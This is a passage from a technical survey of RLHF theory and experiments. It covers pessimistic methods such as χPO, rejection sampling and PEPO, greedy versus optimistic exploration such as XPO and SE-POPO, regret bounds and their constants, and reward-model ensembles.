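The last term is the regret from overoptimisation, and C/2η is the regret from limiting optimisation. The two terms are equal at η = √C/ε, where the bound becomes 2√(C · ε²), eight times the floor. In the running case, η is 500 and the bound is 0.10. The bound holds for every policy at once, including the reference policy, for which C = 1, so at η = 500 the new policy can be at most 0.036 worse than the reference policy.

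### Pessimism by rejection sampling

The 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues applies this penalty without training the language model at all. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives the optimal policy,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{η(r̂(x, y) − λ), 0},

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ disappear, and the weight of the others grows in a straight line with their scores instead of exponentially. Huang and colleagues sample from this policy as follows:

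1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max{η(r̂ − λ), 0} average 1 over the sample.
3. Draw responses from the reference policy one at a time, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible.
4. Return the first response accepted. If N draws produce none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

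Because acceptance is random, a high score makes a response more likely to be selected but doesn't guarantee it. In best-of-N, N determines both the degree of caution and the amount of sampling. With this method, the developer sets the degree of caution through η, and N only has to be large enough for the sampling to work. For a fixed η, the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so increasing N further could still make the policy worse, but not worse than the bound allows.

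The required N is moderate, since it grows roughly in proportion to ηR. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 10, step 3 needs at most about 11 draws per accepted response on average. The same procedure with a KL penalty could need about 22,000, because its largest weight can be as high as e^10. Huang and colleagues proved that any method restricted to sampling and scoring needs at least order 1/ε draws to reach the floor, and their method needs close to that number. Choosing η remains difficult because the best value depends on C and ε, which a developer rarely knows.

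### Tests on grade-school mathematics and other subjects

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder problems from MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general-knowledge test (MMLU). The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them.

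On GSM8K with the smallest reward model (1.4 billion parameters), best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while its proxy reward kept rising. Under rejection sampling, accuracy rose with N and did not later fall, and the proxy reward levelled off.

The following table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 responses per problem:

| Task | Method | 1.4B reward model | 2B | 3B | 7B |
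|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Rejection sampling | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU | Rejection sampling | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH | Rejection sampling | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

Rejection sampling had the higher average in eight of the twelve cases and was never more than a point behind. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N made the policy worse than it started. Many of the other gaps are within the error margins, which are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tasks.

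The comparison also favours rejection sampling, which used the best η for each case while best-of-N was fixed at N = 8,192. A smaller N would have avoided some of best-of-N's losses. The experiment supports the claim that rejection sampling tolerates a large computing budget, but it doesn't show that rejection sampling beats a well-tuned best-of-N. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts little difference in this setting, since C and C_∞ are equal when answers are simply right or wrong. They expect larger gains when the reward has finer grades, as when a grader checks a whole proof.

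### Building the penalty into preference training

In 2024, Huang and colleagues put the χ² penalty into a training method, χPO, which changes one line of DPO. It replaces DPO's implied reward for a response, (1/η) · log w, with (1/η) · (w + log w). The policy can then multiply a response's probability by 5,000 only if the implied reward is about 5,000/η. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, which would make it impossible to recover a reward from the policy.

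Up to constants, χPO's regret is at most

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / M),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, V limits the range of implied rewards, and η is tuned to C. Without that tuning, C replaces √C. The factor e^(2R), which has the same source as the large constants in the bounds on parameter error, is 55 for R = 2 and 2,981 for R = 4. The theorem also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy wrote the responses, and that the candidates include the optimal penalised policy.

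Huang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a problem in which a safe response is worth ½ and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. All other responses are worth 0. In about 14% of datasets, neither rare response appears. There is then no way to tell from the data which of the two is good, and the reward model may give the worthless one a score of 1.

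With n = 10,000 and η = 20, a KL-penalised policy built on that reward model gives the worthless response 69% of the time and loses 0.34 relative to the safe response. The χPO policy gives the worthless response about 0.05% of the time and loses 0.0004. The KL policy gives the safe response only 31% of the time, down from 50%, although the data contained no evidence against it. This example offers one explanation for why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred and rejected responses together in practice.

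KL regularisation does better in this example when η is chosen more carefully, losing only 0.01 at η = 9.2. The example therefore shows that the method is sensitive to η, but not that it fails for every η. Huang and colleagues needed a more elaborate construction to show that, and DPO combined with an extra loss for imitating good responses fails on the same construction.

To handle label noise, *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces χPO's logarithmic loss with a squared error on the predicted probability. The variant is meant for labels that someone has corrupted or deliberately randomised to protect privacy.

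### When another model wrote the responses

χPO's guarantee requires the reference policy to have written the responses in the dataset. Many developers train on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, proposed a method called PEPO for this situation.

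PEPO divides the comparisons into L equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. The training objective requires a smaller lead for the preferred response where there are few comparisons. To answer a prompt, PEPO weights each response by the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after an adjustment that puts the policies on a common scale. A response that one policy overrates because of a lucky comparison therefore gets little weight unless the others also give it a high probability. Rejection sampling can draw exactly from this combined policy, but takes longer when the policies differ more.

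The theorem bounds the KL-regularised regret by a quantity that depends on the coverage of the policy to be matched, and it does not require knowing who wrote the responses. But it applies only when prompts and responses form a finite list with no shared structure. The bound on squared regret grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, which makes it uninformative for language models. With 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses, it would require 84 policies for 95% confidence, while the experiments used two or three.

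Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often an automatic judge preferred the result to the initial model:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off. Using too many policies worsened results for two of the models, because each policy then had less data. These runs used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token, to which the theorem's guarantee does not apply. The results are therefore evidence that agreement between separately trained policies helps in practice, but they do not test the bound.

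### When the plain estimate is enough

The case for pessimism seems to conflict with a result in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which bounds the regret of a method that leaves no margin for uncertainty. The method fits the MLE and returns the ordinary KL-regularised policy. It needs order 1/τ comparisons to bring the regret down to τ, whereas the pessimistic guarantees of Zhu and of Huang and their colleagues need order 1/τ². Cutting the regret by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

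The difference begins with the objective. Wu and colleagues use the regularised regret from the first section, which includes the KL penalty and equals (1/η) · KL(π̂ ‖ π\*), where π\* is the optimal regularised policy under the true reward. A KL divergence is flat around zero, so for small errors

regret ≈ (η/2) · Var(r̂ − r\*),

with the variance taken over the policy's responses. In the ice example at η = 1, doubling the error in the learned lead from 0.15 to 0.30 roughly quadruples the regret. Since the squared error falls like 1/M, so does the regret. A policy that simply picks the highest score has no such cushion, because a small error can flip the ranking and cost as much as the error itself.

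The bound also depends on coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1, a KL-regularised policy can't give any response more than e^η times its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every candidate policy to some degree, and optimisation can't move the policy to responses where the reward estimate is arbitrarily bad. Wu and colleagues define coverage using the empirical frequencies of responses in the dataset. Taken literally, this definition requires every possible response to appear in the dataset. If their coverage coefficient instead refers to the distribution from which the responses were sampled, it equals 1 when that distribution is the reference policy.

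The price is in the constants. With a coverage coefficient of 1, the theorem asks for

M ≥ 6η · e^(2η+1) · log(|R|/δ) / τ,

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. If the logarithm is 10 and the target regret is 0.1, this comes to about 12,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 180 million at η = 5.

The example with two rare responses shows how both sets of theorems can be true. Under KL, the worthless response is e^(η/2)/n times as likely as the safe one. For any fixed η, this ratio vanishes as the dataset grows, as Wu and colleagues' theorem implies. At η = 20, it is 2.2 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.002 with ten million. Huang and colleagues let optimisation become stronger as data accumulate, because they want to approach the best covered policy without a penalty. A KL-regularised policy can do that only if η grows, and the constant factor 6η · e^(2η+1) then grows exponentially.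 Suppose the reference policy gives a response 4% of the time, and that response is one point better than the rest. To give it 90% of the time, the KL-regularised policy needs an η of about 5.4, which makes the factor over 4 million, compared with 121 at η = 1.

Barla and colleagues' theorem contains both rates. Their bound on KL-regularised regret is the smaller of two terms,

√(C · K/M) and η · C_∞ · K/M,

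where K collects the remaining factors. If C and C_∞ are equal, the second term is the smaller one exactly when the bound is below 1/η. At η = 1, the faster rate takes over as soon as the bound falls below 1, which is the whole range of rewards in Wu and colleagues' setting. At η = 100, it applies only to a developer who already has enough data to guarantee a regret of 0.01. PEPO is itself pessimistic, so the faster rate comes from the regularised objective and not from leaving pessimism out.

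The contrast is similar when people's preferences don't follow from any single reward and the goal is a policy that no rival beats on average. Huang and colleagues proved in 2024 that covering one good policy is not enough for any method if the goal has no KL term. When the goal includes one, Wu and colleagues show that order 1/τ comparisons are again enough, though the constant now includes e^(8η).

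With a fixed dataset, the choice of method therefore depends on how strongly the developer will optimise the policy against the reward model. If η is small and the reference policy generated the responses, the plain estimate is adequate and the developer can avoid computing margins. If the developer wants the policy to move far from the reference policy, the plain estimate requires an exponentially larger dataset, while a χ² penalty or an explicit margin gives a usable guarantee with far less data.

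## Regret bounds when new comparisons are collected: is deliberate exploration needed?

A developer who can collect new comparisons can ask judges about responses they have rarely compared, whereas a developer with a fixed dataset can only be cautious about them. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives, the developer chooses two responses to it, a judge picks one, and the developer updates the reward model and the policy.

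Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the theory of this problem to research on duelling bandits, including a 2012 paper by Yue and colleagues. In a duelling bandit, the learner sees only which of two arms won, so how much it learns about an arm depends on the opponent it chooses. It learns nothing by comparing an arm with itself and very little by comparing it with a much worse one.

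The usual measure of success is the regularised regret from the first section, added up over all the rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J(π\*) − J(π_t)].

Here J is the KL-penalised objective under the true reward, π\* is the policy that maximises it, and π_t is the policy in round t. If the regret grows like log T, the average loss per round falls almost as fast as 1/T, compared with only 1/√T if the regret grows like √T.

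Several of the algorithms below draw one response from π_t and the other from the reference policy, but their regret includes only that of π_t. A logarithmic bound on this regret therefore doesn't cover the reference policy's responses, which users might also see. In the ice example at η = 1, the reference policy has a regret of 0.12 per round, so counting its responses would add 120,000 over a million rounds, however well π_t performed.

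### The costs of exploring

Exploration uses up labels that a developer could have collected on ordinary responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives medical assistance as an example where each label may need an expert's careful judgement, and proposes choosing the most informative pairs to reduce the number needed. Exploration also takes computation, because the developer has to work out which responses are uncertain. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names tractable query selection and annotators' workload as the two main open challenges. If ordinary users do the judging, they also have to read responses that the developer chose because their quality was uncertain.

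*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that a fixed dataset must already be diverse and informative, so whoever collects it still has to solve the exploration problem.

### When ordinary sampling misses a good response

The simplest approach is passive exploration, in which the developer samples from the current policy and relies on its randomness for variety. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail for online DPO, which repeatedly draws two responses from the current policy, gets a label and retrains on all the labels so far. For any η above about 11.5, there is a two-response problem on which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ · e^(η/8) rounds has a regularised regret of at least 1/8.

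That is only about six rounds at η = 20, but about 134,000 at η = 100. For example, suppose the reference policy gives the better of two responses once in 268,000 draws, and its true reward is higher by 1. At η = 100, the KL penalty for always giving it would be only 0.125, so the optimal policy gives it almost every time. But after 134,000 rounds of passive sampling, there is a 37% chance that it has never appeared. Until it does, every comparison is between two copies of the worse response, so the labels contain no information.

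### Optimism as an extra term in the loss

An optimistic algorithm treats an uncertain response as though it were as good as it could plausibly be. If the response is good, the policy gains reward, and if not, the resulting comparison corrects the estimate. This optimistic value is hard to compute for a neural network.

Xie and colleagues avoid that computation. Their method, XPO, draws one response in each round from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy. It then chooses the policy that minimises

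α Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ((1/η) log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − (1/η) log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first, weighted by α, lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy has already given. In the two-response example, the labels don't counteract this effect, so the policy shifts towards the rare response and soon samples it.

The link with optimism comes from DPO's implied reward. Every policy satisfies

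log π(ỹ) = log π_ref(ỹ) + η(r̂(ỹ) − V̂),

where V̂ is the highest penalised reward available according to r̂. Making log π(ỹ) small therefore means making V̂ large compared with r̂(ỹ). Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favours the one according to which the reference policy's responses fall furthest short of what is possible.

Xie and colleagues prove that the best policy found in T rounds has a regularised regret of at most order

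(V + R) · e^(2R) · log T · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) / T).

R is the reward range, V bounds the implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The *coverability* C_cov is the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y) over all candidate policies and responses, with the distribution μ chosen to make this maximum as small as possible. It measures how well the best μ covers the candidates, whereas the coverage coefficients for a fixed dataset depend on the distribution that produced the data. In the two-response example, the ratio is at most 2 for every policy when μ is an even split, but reaches 268,000 when μ is the reference policy.

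The guarantee has no factor of e^η, so it stays useful for a policy that moves far from the reference policy. However, it assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the objective. The exploration term makes the objective non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect optimisation to get harder as η grows. The theoretical value of α also depends on C_cov, so a developer would have to estimate C_cov or tune α.

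They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a preference model as judge. Each of three training rounds used a set of 20,000 prompts and two responses per prompt. The final scores on two chat benchmarks and a set of grade-school mathematics problems were:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO without exploration | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
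| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on the chat benchmarks can differ by three or four points between training runs with different random seeds. The chat gains of about two points could therefore be due to chance. After the first round, XPO was slightly behind on both benchmarks.

### A weak opponent teaches little

XPO's regret bound grows exponentially with the reward range R. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), which becomes a factor of e^(4R) in the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret. That factor is about 55 for R = 1 and about 500 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues described exponential dependence on the range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, and every earlier guarantee they knew of had it.

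Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of opponent, the response that a new response is compared against. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new response has the same reward as the current best one or a reward 1 higher. If the opponent is the current best, the new response wins with probability σ(0) = 50% in the first case and σ(1) = 73.1% in the second, and the developer needs about 45 comparisons to tell the two cases apart with 5% error rates. If the opponent's reward is 5 lower than the current best's, the probabilities are σ(5) = 99.33% and σ(6) = 99.75%, and the developer needs about 2,600 comparisons because the new response wins almost every time in both cases.

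In general, an error in a predicted win probability corresponds to a reward error larger by a factor of 1/σ′(Δ), where Δ is the lead and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. This factor is 4 when two responses are equal and about 150 at a lead of 5, and it grows like e^Δ beyond that. Large leads are common in practice. For example, if a question has one correct answer, nearly every judge will prefer it to a wrong one.

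The reference policy is a natural opponent at first but becomes a poor one as training improves the current policy. Drawing both responses from the current policy would keep the opponents evenly matched, but Xie and colleagues found that this can stop XPO from exploring adequately at large η, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

### Replacing the opponent as the policy improves

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, divides training into about R intervals. Within each interval, a fixed policy supplies all the opponents, and the method trains another policy to win against them as often as possible. That policy then supplies the opponents for the next interval. The exploration bonus rewards a high predicted win rate against the current opponents instead of a high predicted reward.

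Two facts make this work. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. So near the opponent's level, converting win rates to rewards multiplies the shortfall by at most a factor proportional to R, rather than one exponential in R. And if the opponent is much worse than the best response, even a rough estimate of win rates is enough to find a response considerably better than the opponent.

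Suppose the opponent starts 6 below the best response, and in each interval the developer finds a response whose win rate is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. The best response wins 99.8% of the time, so the new one wins at least 89.8%, which is a lead of 2.2. Making it the next opponent leaves a gap of 3.8. Three more intervals reduce the gap to 1.8, 0.7 and 0.4. To get within 0.4 using only the original opponent, the developer would have to estimate win rates to within about 0.13 percentage points.

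Reaching a regret of τ with this approach takes on the order of d · R⁷ · log(N/δ) / τ² samples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and N is the number of candidate reward functions (unrelated to best-of-N). Doubling R multiplies this requirement by 128, whereas under XPO's bound, going from R = 5 to R = 10 multiplies it by at least 500 million. Regret here doesn't include a KL penalty, and the theorem requires η to grow faster than √T. The main version also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, although Chen and colleagues extend it to more general models.

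Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, get a polynomial bound with a different method, which chooses queries to reduce uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The regret bound grows like T^((b+1)/(b+2)), where b is a positive setting that balances reward against distribution shift. With b = 1 it grows like T^(2/3), which means slower learning than a √T bound, but it is polynomial in every parameter of the model.

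Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with XPO and with DPO without exploration, again over three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A reward model acted as judge. The same reward model decided the win rates in the first two columns, while AlpacaEval 2 used a different judge:

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
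| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO scored highest on all three measures, but its lead was only about one percentage point when the judge was the same one that supplied its training labels. Its AlpacaEval 2 lead over DPO was four points, about the size of the variation that Xie and colleagues saw between training runs. Of nine academic tasks, SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

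The exploration term may also bias the policy toward longer responses. Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the log probability of sampled responses encourages the policy to write more, and both exploring methods produced longer responses than DPO. The full SE-POPO objective contains another term that should counteract this, but they left it out because sampling from the current policy during training was too slow.

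Chen and colleagues tested the effect of weak opponents more directly by running DPO without an exploration bonus and changing only the source of the second response. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward rose from −3.35 after the second round to −0.02 after the third. When the reference policy supplied the second response, it rose from −4.09 to −2.63. These figures correct the printed table, which swaps the two third-round averages and so contradicts the accompanying discussion and the main results. Win rates against the initial model differed much less, at 91.2% and 89.4% respectively, so a policy can beat a weak opponent about 90% of the time and still have a lot of room to improve.

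### How greedy sampling keeps exploring

In an ordinary bandit problem, greedy sampling can fail permanently after a little bad luck. If the best arm loses its first comparison, its estimate drops below the others', so the learner stops choosing it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

A KL-regularised policy never completely stops choosing any response that the reference policy can give. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that it can't lower a response's probability by more than a factor of e^η, the same limit that applies to raising it. If the reference policy gives a response 10% of the time, the optimised policy gives it at least 3.7% of the time at η = 1, even if the reward model scores it as low as possible and everything else as high as possible. The minimum falls to about once in 1,500 rounds at η = 5 and about once in 220,000 at η = 10.

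Wu and colleagues' online algorithm relies only on this randomness for exploration. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, refits the MLE to all the comparisons, and takes the optimal KL-regularised policy for the new reward model. Their theorem gives regret of order e^η · d_E · log(NT/δ). The *eluder dimension* d_E measures how often a reward model that fits all the earlier data can still be wrong about a new response. For K unrelated arms, it is about K · log T.

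Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension, which can be very large for flexible reward models. They proved that the same algorithm has a regret of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ)

under the Bradley–Terry model. Their argument is easiest to follow when judges report a noisy numerical reward for a single response, and it has three steps:

1. The regret in round t is at most η times the mean squared error of the current reward estimate. The average is over the responses of a policy that is optimal for some mixture of the estimated and true rewards.
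2. The probabilities that any two candidate policies give the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). The error in step 1 is therefore at most e^(2η) times the error on the responses of any earlier policy. Because the reward model fits the earlier data, its squared errors summed over the t − 1 earlier rounds are at most of order log(NT/δ). The average over those rounds is smaller by a factor of t − 1.
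3. The regret in round t is thus at most of order η · e^(2η) · log(NT/δ) / t. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives log T.

The penalty keeps all candidate policies close to one another, so data from every earlier round provides evidence about the current policy. Without the penalty, a new policy could concentrate on responses to which all the earlier ones gave little or no probability, and the second step would fail.

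The approach also works for preferences that no single reward can explain. For that case, Wang and colleagues reduced the constant in Wu and colleagues' bound from η · e^(3η) + η³ · e^(9η) to η · e^η. At η = 1, the constant falls from about 8,100 to 2.7. They did not change the algorithm, so large constants in such bounds can come from the proof rather than the method.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that greedy sampling has a regret of order η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min under any strongly convex penalty, so the KL divergence is not essential either. Here d is the number of features and C_min measures how well the available responses cover them. This coverage assumption replaces the bounded ratio, which removes the factor e^η from the bound. The factor d⁴ is 625 for five features but about 3 · 10¹⁴ for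 the 4,096 features of a typical 8-billion-parameter model.

### The size of the exponential factor

For rewards between 0 and 1, the factor η · e^(2η) in Wang and colleagues' bound is 7.4 at η = 1 and about 110,000 at η = 5. A developer can't avoid the large factor by rescaling the rewards, because a reward range of 5 at η = 1 allows the policy to move as far from the reference policy as a range of 1 at η = 5 does.

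The proof for numerical rewards gives explicit constants, so we can compare its guarantee with the regret from never updating the reference policy. That regularised regret is at most 0.12 per round at η = 1 and 0.48 at η = 5. With 1,000 candidate reward functions and 95% confidence, the guarantee for greedy sampling improves on these bounds only after about 4 million rounds at η = 1 and about 35 billion at η = 5. The theorem therefore explains why greedy sampling eventually works, but we can infer little from it about runs of practical length.

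Simulations suggest that greedy sampling learns much faster than the guarantee implies. Wu and colleagues compared it with optimistic methods that used two strengths of exploration bonus, in a setting with six possible responses and five-dimensional features. All the methods converged at about the same rate, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher cumulative regret. They used η = 1 throughout, which favours greedy sampling.

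Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Judges reported numerical rewards, and each run lasted 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than an optimistic algorithm at small and moderate η, but higher regret once η was large enough. The two studies' results differ slightly at small η, perhaps because they used different feedback and different exploration bonuses. Both problems are far simpler than training a language model.

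### When optimism has the better bound

Wang and colleagues also analysed an optimistic method for Bradley–Terry preferences. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

min{η · d_E, √(d_E · T)}.

This is better than the greedy bound when the eluder dimension is smaller than about e^(2η) · log T. Over a million rounds, that threshold is about 100 at η = 1 and 300,000 at η = 5. For K unrelated arms, the factors of log T cancel, and optimism has the better bound when there are fewer than about 7 arms at η = 1 or 22,000 arms at η = 5, ignoring constants. A flexible reward model can have a very large eluder dimension, so greedy sampling may have the better guarantee for a language model that stays close to its reference policy. However, the method with the better upper bound does not necessarily perform better. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, greedy sampling did well with only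 three arms.

A lower bound is needed to show how much regret is unavoidable. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove one for K unrelated arms with noisy numerical rewards. Their bounds, with some logarithmic factors omitted, are:

| Strength of optimisation | Optimistic algorithm, at most | Any algorithm, at least |
|---|---|---|
| η below √(T/K) | η · K · (log T)² | η · K · log(T/(η²K)) |
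| η above √(T/K) | √(KT · log T) | √(KT) |

The upper and lower bounds for smaller η differ only by a factor of log T. Ji and colleagues suspect that this factor comes from requiring the upper bound to hold with high probability in every round.

The algorithm adds a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ)/n) to the average reward of an arm that it has tried n times. With four arms, a million rounds and 95% confidence, the bonus is about 0.6 after 100 tries and 0.06 after 10,000. Regret under a KL penalty depends on the squared error, so each further try of an arm adds roughly η/n to the regret. The total for each arm therefore grows logarithmically with the number of tries.

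The lower bound uses a problem in which half of the arms have rewards slightly above or below ½. After t rounds, no algorithm can reliably tell which side an arm is on if its reward differs from ½ by about √(K/t). Each mistake adds regret of order η/t, and a constant fraction of the K arms remain uncertain, so the regret per round is of order ηK/t. Summing over rounds gives the logarithm.

These results help separate the regret inherent in the problem from the regret caused by greedy sampling. For numerical rewards, the unavoidable regret grows in proportion to η until it reaches √(KT), and an optimistic algorithm comes close to this. The exponential factor therefore comes from relying on the policy's own randomness, or from the existing proofs, rather than from the KL-regularised problem itself. Xie and colleagues' result for online DPO suggests that at least part of the factor is not an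 artefact of the proofs. Ji and colleagues' lower bound does not settle the best possible rate for preference data, because they did not study comparisons, whose labels become uninformative when one response has a much higher reward than the other.

### Regret against the regularised optimum

Logarithmic regularised regret means a policy quickly approaches π\*, which can itself be mediocre. In the ice example at η = 1, a policy that matched π\* from the start would still earn about 270,000 less reward over a million rounds than one that always answered correctly. Ji and colleagues note that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not have the best possible ordinary regret.

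Raising η brings π\* closer to the best policy but, as with a fixed dataset, makes the greedy bound exponentially larger. If the correct answer makes up half of the reference policy's responses and its reward is 1 higher than that of the other answers, π\* gives it 99% of the time at η = 4.6. At that value, the factor η · e^(2η) in the bound is about 45,000. A rarer correct answer needs a larger η, which makes the factor larger too. Greedy sampling is thus a sound choice for small improvements to a policy that already gives good responses fairly often. The theoretical case for deliberate exploration is strongest when good responses are rare.

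### When the true reward is outside the model

The guarantees for greedy sampling and for optimism also assume that the true reward is among the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study what happens when it is not. Suppose the best candidate can be wrong by as much as ζ on some response. Their optimistic algorithm then has a regret of order

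η · [d_E · log(NT/δ) + T · ζ²].

The new term grows in proportion to T, so the average regret no longer tends to zero. With η = 5 and ζ = 0.1, the term adds about 0.05 per round, ignoring constants. Collecting more data can't remove it, and stronger optimisation makes it larger. The algorithm adds ζ to its exploration bonus, so the user must know ζ in advance, although Hong and colleagues describe a way to try several values. They consider only numerical rewards and leave preference feedback for future work.

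Consistent bias in the judges is a different problem, because a reward model may be able to represent the biased preferences perfectly. As with pessimism, the guarantees then apply to the reward that the labels reflect, not the one the developer wants. Exploration can make the policy worse sooner by finding more responses that the judges overrate.

### Label savings measured so far

Xie and colleagues point out that early research on active exploration for language models, by Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024), did not update the language model itself. Any reduction in the labels needed to train the reward model, or to select responses with it, may therefore not carry over to a policy that changes as the labels arrive.

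Xie and colleagues' experiment does update the policy. They compared XPO with an existing model that had used eight responses per prompt, keeping the best and the worst for training. XPO used two, a quarter as many, and scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 against the other model's 31.7, and 27.2 on Arena-Hard against 23.1. The quality is similar, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration, because DPO without exploration also used only two responses per prompt. It scored 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 24.9 on Arena-Hard.

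Comparing the exploring methods with DPO round by round gives a better estimate. If every round uses the same number of labels and scores rise steadily within a round, one can work out when each method reaches DPO's final score:

| Experiment | Measure | DPO, round 3 | Exploring method, round 2 | Exploring method, round 3 | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, XPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 29.4 | 14% |
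| Xie and colleagues, XPO | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 19% |
| Chen and colleagues, XPO | Held-out prompts | 72.4% | 67.3% | 73.0% | 4% |
| Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO | Held-out prompts | 72.4% | 68.2% | 73.3% | 6% |
| Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO | AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 89.1% | 92.4% | 11% |

These estimates are rough, and for the chat benchmarks the variation between training runs is large enough to erase the saving. The estimated savings are still far below the exponential savings that theory allows. One likely reason is that the starting models already gave good responses often enough for ordinary sampling to find them. Three large rounds also leave few opportunities to use what exploration discovers. Both experiments used a model as the judge, so they do not show how much human labelling exploration would save.

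## Controlled tests of remedies on language models

The constants in most regret bounds are too large for a developer to predict whether a remedy will help a particular language model. Experiments can show this if the researcher can measure true reward well enough to see when it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping, which suggests judging a remedy by whether it raises true reward at the same KL divergence, not merely by whether it limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

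### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same task. When its members disagree about a response, some of them must be wrong, so their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. In October 2023, Coste and colleagues tested three rules for turning the members' scores into one:

- mean: the average score
- minimum: the lowest score
- variance-penalised: the average score − c · (variance of the scores)

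The rules differ when a single member makes a large mistake:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.5 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Q | 1.2 from every member | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Under the mean, one overestimate is enough for P to win. The other two rules choose Q.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same 46,000 comparisons. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

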